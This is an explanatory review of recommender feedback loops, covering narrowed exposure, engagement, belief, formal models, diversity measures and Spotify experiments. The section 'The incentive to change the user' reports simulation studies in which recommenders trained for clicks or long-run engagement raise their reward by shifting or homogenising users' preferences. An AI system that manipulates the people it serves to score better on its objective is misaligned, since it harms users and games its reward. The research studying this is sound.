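# Recommender feedback loops: the evidence on narrowed exposure, engagement and user belief

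## How a recommender learns from its users, and three claims about the result

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders pick the products on Amazon's home page, the films in Netflix's rows, the next video on YouTube and much of what appears in a Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X feed. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Most social media companies did not adopt them until the 2010s. The systems base their predictions on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Engagement with current recommendations becomes data for later ones, and this cycle is the feedback loop. Critics have blamed it for narrower reading, heavier use and hardened opinions, often all together.

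### The stages of the loop

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes how these systems work. A large platform has too many posts to score every one for every user, so a fast, rough step called candidate generation cuts the pool to a few hundred. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or keep watching each candidate. The system sorts the candidates by that prediction, makes some adjustments and shows the top of the list. It then records what the user does next. That behavior becomes part of the history used to make later predictions about the user, and it affects predictions about everyone when the company retrains the model.

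The recommender predicts how a user will respond to an item based on how similar users responded to similar items. It measures similarity mostly by behaviour. Two users are similar if they engaged with the same posts, and two posts are similar if the same users engaged with them. Records of this behaviour accumulate quickly. Narayanan calculates in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, generates records on more than half a million videos.

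Which response to predict is the company's decision. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, got a flood of misleading thumbnails, and changed to expected watch time. Facebook in 2018 adopted a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Here P is the model's predicted probability of each response, and engineers set each weight w by hand. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a comment, a holiday photo with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A provocative post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so it ranks higher. Similarly, the feed code that X released in 2026 gathers posts from followed accounts and a global pool, predicts engagement probabilities for each post, and ranks the posts by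 a weighted combination of those probabilities.

### One new user, three rounds

Suppose Maya opens a new video app that carries four topics: cooking, football, music and politics. The app has no record of her behaviour and little information about her beyond her language and location, so it shows her twelve videos, three from each topic. She clicks two of the cooking videos and one of the football videos.

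The app needs to estimate Maya's click rate for each topic. A simple estimate is (clicks + 1) ÷ (videos shown + 2), which starts at one half and changes as she is shown more videos. It gives 0.6 for cooking, 0.4 for football and 0.2 each for music and politics. If the app divides the next twelve slots in proportion to these estimates, cooking gets five, football three, and music and politics two each. Maya then clicks three of the cooking videos and one of the football videos. Her totals are now five clicks from eight cooking videos, two from six football videos, and none from five videos each in music and politics. The estimates become 0.60, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.14. Round three therefore has six cooking videos, four football, one music and one politics.

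Maya may well like music. Someone who clicks on one music video in three will click on none out of five about 13 per cent of the time (two thirds to the fifth power). With only one music slot per round, the recommender will now be slow to correct its record of her interests. Her early clicks shaped what she saw, which limited what she could click on afterwards.

The sharing rule in this example is gentle, since an app that ranked topics strictly by prediction would have filled round two with cooking. Real platforms avoid doing that, partly because their predictions are poor. On most of them, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. Designers therefore spread a feed across posters and topics, and include some unfamiliar material to learn whether the user likes it. Comparing users with one another can also widen a feed. If people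 who click cooking videos tend to click gardening videos too, Maya may get gardening, which she has never looked for. Whether the loop narrows or broadens a feed depends on the balance of these forces. Researchers can explore this balance with formal models, but they need measurements to settle the question.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The first claim is that the loop narrows exposure, meaning what the platform shows a user. The second is that it raises engagement. The third, which worries people most, is that it entrenches or changes what users believe. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

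A feed can narrow and bore its reader, in which case engagement falls. A feed that introduces Maya to gardening can raise engagement while broadening her exposure. Moving away from engagement can even carry a risk of narrowing: *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking posts by what users said they preferred reduced angry and partisan content but might reinforce echo chambers. (An echo chamber is the strengthening of an interest or belief by repeated exposure to similar content.)

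Belief is even less directly connected to the feedback loop. Maya could watch cooking videos for a year without changing her mind about anything, and clicking on something doesn't mean she agrees with it. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) cites a finding that people who browse white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to also read the *New York Times* online in the same month. Opinions can also change without a feedback loop. Watching more Fox News, which broadcasts the same thing to everyone, has a modest effect on how people vote.

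In the loop Stray and his co-authors describe, what users engage with affects what they see, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with next. The recommender directly controls only the first of these three links. Human psychology and the rest of society govern the other two. The researchers found some evidence for each link, usually with small or context-dependent effects, but no study that showed the full loop in real users.

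Combining separate studies does not demonstrate the full feedback loop either. Automated accounts that watch partisan videos receive more of them, and political advertisements shift opinions a little. But the accounts watch more consistently than most people do, and the advertising studies involve different content, different people and different measures of the outcome. Stray and colleagues also point out that the loop need not keep getting stronger, since people have limited time and also get information from friends, family and other sources.

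### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The worry grew out of a proposal by Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab. In *Being Digital* (1995), he looked forward to software that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and compile a summary for a single reader. He called this personal paper the Daily Me and, in the extract in Elon University's *Chapter 12*, described it as a newspaper "printed in an edition of one". In a further extract held by Elon University, he adds a Daily Us for Sunday afternoons, when a reader would rather come across things by chance. The reader would use a knob to turn personalisation up or down and a slider to move the politics of the news from left to right.

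Cass Sunstein, a law professor, used the phrase as a warning. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he argued that democracy depends on citizens encountering material they did not choose and having experiences in common, and that perfect filtering threatens both. He was then thinking mainly of people who filter for themselves. In *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* (2007), he observed that nobody needs to build a Daily Me any more, because collaborative filtering (recommending what similar people liked) lets others build it for them.

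Sunstein's evidence about belief, though, came from conversation. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, about 60 people, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, discussed civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes in like-minded groups of five or six. In almost every case their anonymous opinions became more extreme. No recommender was involved, and one of Sunstein's explanations, that people adjust their views to look good to the rest of the group, applies poorly to someone scrolling alone. In *#Republic* (2018), he writes that his central claims are "not empirical" and concern ideals.

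Eli Pariser, an activist with the advocacy group MoveOn.org, coined the term that stuck, "filter bubble". *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes "prediction engines" that create a separate universe of information for each person. The company now controlled the filtering, whereas Negroponte had imagined the reader controlling it. Pariser thought the bubble differed from a partisan newspaper because each person is alone in it, cannot see it and never chose to enter it. In an interview with The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he said that a Like is a poor proxy for what people would like to see, and a worse one for what they need to see.

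Pariser used "filter bubble" loosely to mean the loss of chance discoveries, self-indoctrination and gossip displacing news, so researchers have had to decide for themselves what to measure. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues searched four databases, found 961 papers, screened them down to 116 and analysed 40 in detail. They chose later batches of papers to fill gaps in their scheme, so the review shows which meanings researchers use but not how common each one is.

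Some of the 40 studies look for a filter bubble in what the system recommends, such as the range of topics and political positions on two news sites. Others test whether the items people click or consume become less varied, and still others test whether what people want or are inclined to think changes. A study that finds varied recommendations therefore does not contradict one that finds people clicking on fewer and fewer topics. A rise in engagement alone is not a filter bubble in any of these senses. Because Albert and colleagues excluded papers mainly about the consequences of a presumed bubble, their review probably omits some of the research on belief.

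### Measuring variety

Even "narrower" has more than one meaning. Individual diversity is how varied one person's exposure or consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how varied it is across all users taken together. A common measure for either is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of each category, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all categories. If someone divides their time equally among four categories, each share is 0.25 and H = −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.39, the highest value four categories allow. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the large category contributes 0.25 and the small ones 0.23 each, which makes 0.94. A person who uses one category only has an entropy of zero. Raising *e* to the power H turns the figure into an equivalent number of equally used categories: 4 in the balanced case and about 2.6 in the lopsided one. Maya's exposure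 fell from 1.39 to 1.31 to 1.13 over her three rounds.

A feed's entropy depends on how researchers draw the categories. A feed that shows only cooking looks varied if baking and barbecue count separately. Entropy also doesn't measure which way a feed leans, so a feed that is 70 per cent left-wing can have the same entropy as one that is 70 per cent right-wing.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. With four users and four items, for example, a new recommender might send everyone to the two most popular items.

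| | What each user consumes | Entropy for each user | Entropy for all users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | User 1 only A, user 2 only B, user 3 only C, user 4 only D | 0 | 1.39 |
| After | All four users divide their time equally between A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each person now consumes a wider variety of items, but the group as a whole consumes a narrower one. If the change were reversed, each person would return to a separate niche and aggregate diversity would double. Sunstein would presumably prefer the "after" row, where people meet something new and share it with their neighbours, but the makers of C and D would not. A report that a recommender "reduced diversity" means little unless it specifies whether the diversity was individual or aggregate, and whether the researchers measured exposure or consumption.

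### Reading an experiment

If heavy users of an algorithmic feed (one whose items a system selects and orders by predicted response) hold more extreme views than light users, the feed may have changed their views, or people with extreme views may enjoy the feed more. To tell these explanations apart, researchers assign feeds at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the assignment.

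Participants in an experiment do not always keep the feed they are assigned. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) and leave another 1,000 on the algorithmic one, and 400 of the first group switch back. Dropping those 400 would bias the comparison, since people who switch back probably differ from people who don't. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as originally assigned, including those 400. If the chronological feed lowers a score by 5 points for the 600 who stay and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 3 points. This is the effect of being assigned the feed, which is usually smaller than the effect on people who complied.

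Whether 3 points is a lot depends on the scale, so researchers often divide by the standard deviation (s.d.), the typical spread of scores across people. If the s.d. is 20 points, a fall of 3 is 0.15 s.d. On a bell-shaped distribution, that fall moves a person from the middle to about the 44th percentile. Smaller effects are common in media research and hard to tell from chance without very many participants.

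Randomisation identifies the effect of whatever the researchers varied, and that may not be the loop. An experiment that shows people a fixed playlist of partisan videos tests the playlist. Four questions therefore apply to every case:

1. Did the system keep learning from participants during the study? If their responses did not alter what they saw next, the study tested a selection of content or a ranking rule, with the loop left open.
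2. Did exposure narrow? The answer should specify individual or aggregate diversity, and it needs data on what people were offered as well as on what they chose.
3. Did engagement rise? Clicks, watch time and return visits can move in different directions, so it matters which of them the researchers counted, and for how long.
4. Did anyone measure belief? That takes a survey or some other evidence of what people think, separate from their clicks and collected late enough for a lasting change to show.

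## What mathematical models and simulations of the loop predict

A formal model of the loop needs a rule for how the recommender picks items and a rule for how the user changes in response. Researchers know a fair amount about the first rule because engineers write it, but they mostly have to invent the second. A computer can then run the loop for thousands of rounds, far longer than most experiments on people, and run it again with one assumption changed. The results show what follows from the assumptions, but not whether real users behave that way.

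### Interest that grows with every click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item by a number, μ. Zero is indifference, positive values are liking and negative values are dislike. The item can be a single video or a whole category such as cooking. When the recommender shows the item, the user clicks with probability

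p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ))

This S-shaped curve, called the sigmoid, gives a 50 per cent chance of a click at an interest of 0, 73 per cent at 1 and 95 per cent at 3. In the researchers' simulation, a click raises μ by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. Maya's tastes would therefore change along with the app's record of her, whereas her three rounds on the video app changed only the record.

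The expected change per showing is the chance of a click times δ, minus the chance of no click times δ:

pδ − (1 − p)δ = δ(2p − 1)

When δ = 0.01, an interest of 0.2 gives a click probability of 0.55 and rises by about 0.001 per showing on average. An interest of 1 rises by about 0.005. Stronger interests therefore grow faster, up to a limit of 0.01 per showing, and dislikes deepen in the same way. On the average path, an interest takes about 330 showings to grow from 0.2 to 1.

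Individual users stray far from the average path because each step moves their interest up or down by 0.01, while the average drift at the start is only a tenth of that. If the recommender keeps showing the item forever, an interest that starts at 0.2 has about a 98 per cent chance of growing without limit, compared with 69 per cent for one that starts at 0.05. In the other 31 per cent of cases, a few unlucky rounds early on turn a mild liking into a permanent dislike.

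Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. Under weak degeneracy, interest passes any given distance but may come back. Under strong degeneracy, it eventually stays beyond any given distance. Both definitions require this to happen with probability one.

Their two main theorems concern an item that the recommender shows without end:

- **Weak degeneracy** follows if there is some threshold at or above which interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. (There is also a technical condition, that these chances vary continuously with interest.)
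- **Strong degeneracy** follows if, in addition, no single step exceeds some fixed size and, once interest is far enough from zero, the average step pushes it further out by at least some fixed amount.

The click rule with a positive δ meets all of these conditions. Every step is 0.01, and the average outward push is at least 0.0046 beyond an interest of 1.

If δ is negative, a click slightly lowers the user's interest and a showing without a click raises it. With δ at −0.01, the expected change is about −0.005 at an interest of 1 and about +0.005 at −1, so interest is pulled back towards zero and spends nearly all its time within about 0.2 of it. Such an interest still counts as weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of outward steps will happen eventually. But reaching 1 would take more than a billion trillion showings, so only strong degeneracy describes anything like a runaway.

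The runaway therefore depends on the psychological assumption that watching something increases interest in it. That is plausible for a drama series and less so for instructions on fixing a tap. In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so δ was negative for about half the items. Interest must go to plus or minus infinity only for the items with a positive δ, although they write that it must do so for every item.

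### Accurate predictions can speed up the process

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and a recommender that showed five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. They compared five rules for choosing which items to show. The table ranks the rules by how quickly the user's interests moved away from where they began, fastest first. The last column comes from further runs of 10,000 steps in which new items kept arriving.

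| Selection rule | How it chooses | Do new items stop the drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knows every item's δ and shows the five highest | No |
| Oracle | Knows the user's exact current interests and shows the five strongest | No |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and shows the highest | Only if the pool grows in proportion to time |
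| Upper confidence bound | Shows unseen items first, then ranks by click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Yes, almost entirely, even if growth slows over time |
| Random | Ignores the user | Yes, even if growth slows over time |

Under every rule except the random one, the recommendations soon narrowed to about five items. The oracle does this because its estimates of the user's interests are always correct. It shows the items the user likes most, the user clicks on them, the user's interest in them grows, and the same items stay on top. A recommender that misjudges the user spreads its recommendations over more items, so each interest has less chance to grow.

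When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the oracle's estimates, interests drifted faster, because the errors led the oracle to items with a larger δ than those it had originally favoured. Only larger errors slowed the drift. A bigger fixed pool of items sped up drift under the two oracles by giving them faster-growing items to find, but slowed it under the other three rules by giving them more to explore.

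New items help because the theorems apply only to items that the recommender shows endlessly, and with enough new material it can limit how often it shows each one. The constant supply of new videos on large platforms may help less than it seems to. If an "item" is a whole category, such as cooking, a thousand new cooking videos add no new items. The model also treats items as independent, so in it, enjoying one baking video has no effect on interest in the next.

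### A model with similar items, and an experiment at Facebook

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticised the earlier model on this point, and for assuming an endless series of showings without specifying how the recommender chooses what to show. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. It multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds the results to get a score, which the sigmoid turns into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. The recommender is more likely to show items with higher scores. Because similar items have similar numbers, a click on one baking video also raises the scores of other baking videos.

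The researchers assumed that users like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. The gap is widest for moderate opinions and shrinks for strong ones. For example, with the sensitivity setting at 0.5, the system predicts a 67 per cent chance that the user likes an item with a score of 0.7, but the true chance is 83 per cent. The system learns from the difference and raises the item's score, but by then the user likes the item more than the new score predicts.

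Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has only one resting point, where the user has no preferences, and that any preference, however slight, moves the system away from it. The proof requires items that vary along every dimension the system uses. They also simulated users on 100,000 invented items and on film and song ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo. The chance of liking an item moved towards zero or one, and recommendations concentrated on items close to the user's initial tastes.

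As in the earlier model, the runaway comes from the assumption about users. If the sensitivity is set to zero, the average update is zero and the system stays where it is. Even with the assumption in place, the movement slows almost to nothing. At a score of 3, the predicted chance is 95 per cent and the true chance is only about 0.002 percentage points higher. The system has no stable resting point mathematically, but an observer could watch such a user for a long time and see no change.

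The same paper reports an experiment on how Facebook's live video recommender handled borderline nudity, which broke no rules but which people may find objectionable after seeing a lot of it. Facebook identified users for whom such videos made up more than a quarter of what they saw, averaged over a week. For about 37,000 of them, it multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 to lower their ranking, and it compared these users with a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2 per cent.

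So the recommender had been showing these users more borderline video than was good even for engagement. This evidence from real users is useful, but it does not confirm the model, because the researchers did not measure what users wanted before or after. The result would be the same if users' taste for borderline video had never changed and the recommender had overestimated it. The paper also reports only the largest gain, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

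### Retraining on data the recommender has shaped

A feedback loop can change users' behaviour even when their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, every user picked one item based on its place in the list and a slightly inaccurate estimate of its value. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, while others retrained after every round on choices that their own earlier lists had influenced.

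To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The researchers compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences, since people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

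When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal, and the extra similarity did not make them more satisfied. The users who became most like their neighbours tended to get the least value from the system. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a simplified model describes them badly.

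Others have since rebuilt this simulation. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces an open tool for such work, includes a version that runs 400 trials of each recommender, compared with ten in the original. In *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), Winecoff, Sun and colleagues report that their reconstruction took months and that part of the result depended on one line of code. They first paired users by their true preferences, which stay the same, instead of by the recommender's changing estimates. With that pairing, two of the recommenders made users *less* alike than the ideal one did.

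Both pairings are reasonable, so a claim about "similar users" is unclear unless it specifies how similarity was judged. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random in the original study, which avoids the problem. Every recommender except the random one still made these pairs more alike than the ideal one did.

Winecoff and colleagues also found that simulation studies measure different things under the same name. Some measure whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others measure whether different people's choices converge. In a simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations prevented each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more similar.

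This pattern, in which individuals diversify while the group converges, is known as the diversity paradox. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found it in a simulation based on Amazon purchases. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), published a few months later, the same researchers revised their view of what happens to individuals. They started with the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years of choices with eight kinds of recommender that retrained every month.

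The main setting was the adoption rate, the chance that a simulated user takes an item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing independently. At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally had more evenly spread consumption, mildly so for shopping and clearly so for music. This difference does not show that recommendations broadened their habits, because individual diversity fell month by month at every adoption rate. Heavy adopters started with more varied consumption and then lost variety much as everyone else did.

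The decline calls for caution because the adoption rates included zero, where nobody takes recommendations, and a decline at that rate cannot come from the recommender. It may come from the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 per cent of the options from a user's own past favourites and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone.

The Gini coefficient, which Barlacchi and colleagues used, is also an awkward measure of diversity because it counts only items the person has already consumed. It is zero when a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches one when a single item dominates. Someone who buys coffee ten times and nothing else therefore scores zero, the most diverse score possible. If they then buy nine new products once each, the score rises to 0.43, which counts as a loss of diversity. Shannon entropy would rise from 0 to 1.73, which counts as a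 gain.

This study gives firmer evidence that users converge, at least in shopping. One recommender raised the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, meaning that a few products accounted for most sales. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, where there were far more items per user, overlap rose by at most 15 per cent. The original records came from real people, but simulated users made all the later choices, so the results do not show the effects of Amazon's or Last.fm's own recommenders.

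### The incentive to change the user

In the models so far, users change as a side effect, but training could also favour recommenders *because* they change users. Suppose Maya always clicks on 40 per cent of the music videos she is shown. She clicks on only 20 per cent of political videos at first, but each one she sees raises that rate by a percentage point, up to 60 per cent. A recommender trained to maximise the chance of the next click will always show her music, and will get about 40 clicks from 100 videos. One that shows only politics will get fewer clicks at first but about 52 in total. If developers reward total clicks over 100 videos, training will favour the second recommender, which gets more clicks by increasing Maya's interest in politics.

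*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general argument that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by altering their interests or driving away those who are hard to please. A system that learns only from its next prediction usually won't learn to change its users, but a different training method can lead it to do so, even if the scoring stays the same.

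In one study, researchers simulated a news service and trained 20 recommenders side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further than ordinary training did. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The researchers also tried moving recommenders between separate groups of readers, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but failed in the news simulation.

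Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changes in interest into the simulation "by construction", so readers always became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top. The experiment shows that selection can exploit this tendency if real people have it. A company that tests several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one with the most return visits would be running a similar selection by hand.

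Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that optimise for long-run engagement. These use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. In their simulation, such a recommender pushed users with varied preferences towards nearly the same ones. The effect was weaker but still present when the recommender optimised only for immediate engagement.

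Deciding which changes in preference are unwanted is harder than detecting changes, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues used the way preferences would develop under random recommendations as their baseline, and penalised a third recommender for moving preferences away from that baseline. On their measure, the long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender still generated engagement, but the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as a lasting interest in gardening that Maya would be glad to have found.

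All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". It is also unclear how many platforms train this way. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning improved real-world performance, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes such methods as still largely experimental and not yet in wide use.

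### Why most people do not reach the extremes

Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, points out that the usual filter-bubble models, when extrapolated, predict full radicalisation within a short time, but that this has not become widespread even though the technology has existed for years. This suggests that the runaway models are wrong about typical users.

The objection needs some care, because an "extreme" in these models is a near-certain click, and a user can click on every cooking video without having been radicalised. But the models also predict clicks poorly. They imply that long-standing users respond to almost everything the recommender shows them, whereas real users skip much of what is in their feeds. This doesn't refute the theorems, which describe what happens eventually and don't specify how long it takes. But that also makes them little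 use for predicting what happens to someone over four years on TikTok.

Trilling argues that many loops limit themselves, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down in a warm room. A reader who gets too many sports stories grows bored and clicks on something else, and the recommender learns to show fewer. Effects also level off, since the tenth article on a subject usually changes a person's mind less than the first. Outside influences weaken the loop too, as Stray and colleagues noted. Trilling proposes that loops between people and algorithms therefore settle into an equilibrium, with material that is neither too close to a user's preferences nor too far from them.

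Boredom could make a large difference, as a small change to the model of Jiang and colleagues shows. The change keeps δ at 0.01 but has each showing also remove a fixed fraction of the user's current interest. If that fraction is 0.5 per cent or more, interest no longer runs away and instead fades towards zero. At 0.4 per cent, a positive interest settles at about 1.8, where the user clicks 86 per cent of the time. At 0.3 per cent, it settles at about 3, where the user clicks 95 per cent of the time. A self-limiting loop can therefore still end up quite narrow, and how narrow depends on tiny differences in how quickly users get bored.

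The balance may also differ between people. In the simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, more sensitive users moved faster and further under the same recommender. Trilling accepts that radicalised groups exist at the fringes of society, and that a system can be harmless to most users and still fail badly for a few. An average across all users could easily hide the harm to those few.

None of these models includes measured values for δ, sensitivity or boredom. Estimating them would require observing the same people many times, and Trilling notes that even in large panel surveys, researchers usually question participants only a handful of times. He recommends following fewer people much more closely, for example by asking them to donate the months or years of records that platforms hold about them.

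## Podcasts, music and films: engagement and the range of what people consume

Streaming services, shops and news sites have the long records of individual behaviour that the modellers lacked. They can also run experiments by changing the recommendations for a random subset of users. In most of these experiments, personalisation raised engagement, but the results on variety conflict. All of them measure only behaviour, so they provide evidence about what people consume but not about what they believe.

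### Spotify's podcast shelf

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 premium Spotify users in seventeen countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, these users saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network selected ten podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age band and country.

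Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent, from about 77 to 99 streams per 1,000 users. The share of users who streamed any podcast rose from 4.8 to 6.5 per cent, and these extra listeners account for all the growth. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have tried a podcast with either shelf streamed very slightly less with the personalised one.

The researchers measured individual diversity by the Shannon entropy of each person's streams across thirteen categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.51 per cent lower in the treatment group (0.549) than in the control group (0.620). This is roughly equivalent to spreading streams evenly over 1.73 categories instead of 1.86. Personalisation also changed who listened, which could bias this comparison, but the estimated fall was almost the same, at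 11.29 per cent, among people who would have listened with or without it.

This figure warrants caution because listeners streamed only about one and a half podcasts each over the fortnight. With so few streams, entropy depends heavily on how podcast makers labelled their shows, because Holtz and colleagues split each stream equally among a show's categories. One episode of a show with four labels scores 1.39, while ten episodes of a show with one label score zero. They could not rule out that some of the fall occurred only because the personalised shelf favoured shows with fewer labels.

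Although each listener's range narrowed slightly, aggregate diversity rose because listeners differed more from one another. The researchers measured how far each listener's mix of categories lay from the group's average mix, and this distance rose by 5.96 per cent, from 0.710 to 0.753. Streams also spread more evenly across the 1,000 most streamed podcasts, where the Gini coefficient (higher when a few shows take most of the streams) fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

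This result depends partly on the control shelf, which offered the same ten podcasts to every German woman in her late twenties, for example. Such a shelf tends to make people's listening more alike. Personalised recommendations did better on aggregate diversity than a list of favourites, but they might not do better than having no shelf at all.

### Why the effects faded

The experiment tested personalisation without a feedback loop. Spotify drew up both sets of recommendations from earlier data, did not update the ten suggestions each participant saw, and hid the shelf as soon as the participant streamed or followed a podcast. The simulated recommenders that narrowed most, by contrast, had retrained on their users' choices. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a small initial narrowing would have grown.

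Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until mid-July, and the differences in streaming and in both kinds of diversity shrank quickly, in some cases to nothing. This is some evidence that two weeks of personalised suggestions do not create a lasting narrow habit, at least for podcasts.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Spotify withdrew the shelf after the experiment and launched the personalised version for everyone in late May. From then on the control group had the treatment too, so the groups would have converged even if personalisation had lasting effects. The useful period is the first few weeks of May, when neither group had the shelf.

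Some of the effect reached other parts of the app during the experiment. Streams that began outside the home screen rose by 10.47 per cent, and their entropy was 3.31 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations can change what people look for on their own initiative. But people may simply have found a show on the shelf and gone back to it later through search or their library.

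### Do varied listeners stay longer?

Holtz and colleagues call their result an "engagement-diversity trade-off". A company might have a commercial reason to care about diversity if people who listen narrowly are more likely to leave. The evidence for that comes from *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), which studied the music listening of over 100 million premium users in July 2019.

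They used a measure that takes account of how similar songs are. Spotify gives every song a position, a list of 40 numbers, such that songs that often share a playlist lie close together. A user's generalist-specialist score is then

GS = Σ w × cos(s, m) ÷ Σ w

where w is the number of times the user played a song, s is the song's position, m is the average position of everything the user played, and the sums run over songs. The cosine is 1 when two positions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Someone who divides their time between two near-identical Beatles songs scores close to 1. Someone who divides it between a funk track and a Gregorian chant at right angles to each other scores about 0.71. Entropy counted by song would give both people 0.69. Low scores mean varied listening, so the second person is more of a generalist.

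For nearly all users, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had shifted towards their own collections and away from Spotify's selections. Generalists, whose listening was varied, were also more likely to stay than specialists, whose listening was narrow. Among highly active users, the share of specialists who left within a year was 3 percentage points above the overall average, while the share of generalists who left was 7 points below it. Among the most active users of the free service, extreme generalists were 35 percentage points more likely than extreme specialists to become paying subscribers.

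These are correlations, and Anderson and colleagues present them as such. A person who loves music may explore widely and also keep paying for it. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and search when they want something new. The category of music chosen by Spotify includes charts and playlists compiled by human editors as well as personalised playlists.

The same paper also reports a randomised experiment on how ranking affects listening. For one week, Spotify varied how it ranked songs in single-decade playlists for 540,000 users of its free service. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised song streams by 25.66 per cent for specialists and 10.03 per cent for generalists. Skips also rose, by 2.89 per cent for specialists and 4.71 per cent for generalists. The experiment shows that personalised ranking increases listening,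 especially for people whose tastes are already narrow. It did not measure whether anyone's listening narrowed, or whether they stayed with Spotify.

That result makes the correlations harder to interpret. If specialists get more out of personalised music, they may well use it more, and heavy use of recommendations will then be correlated with narrow listening even if recommendations don't narrow what anyone listens to.

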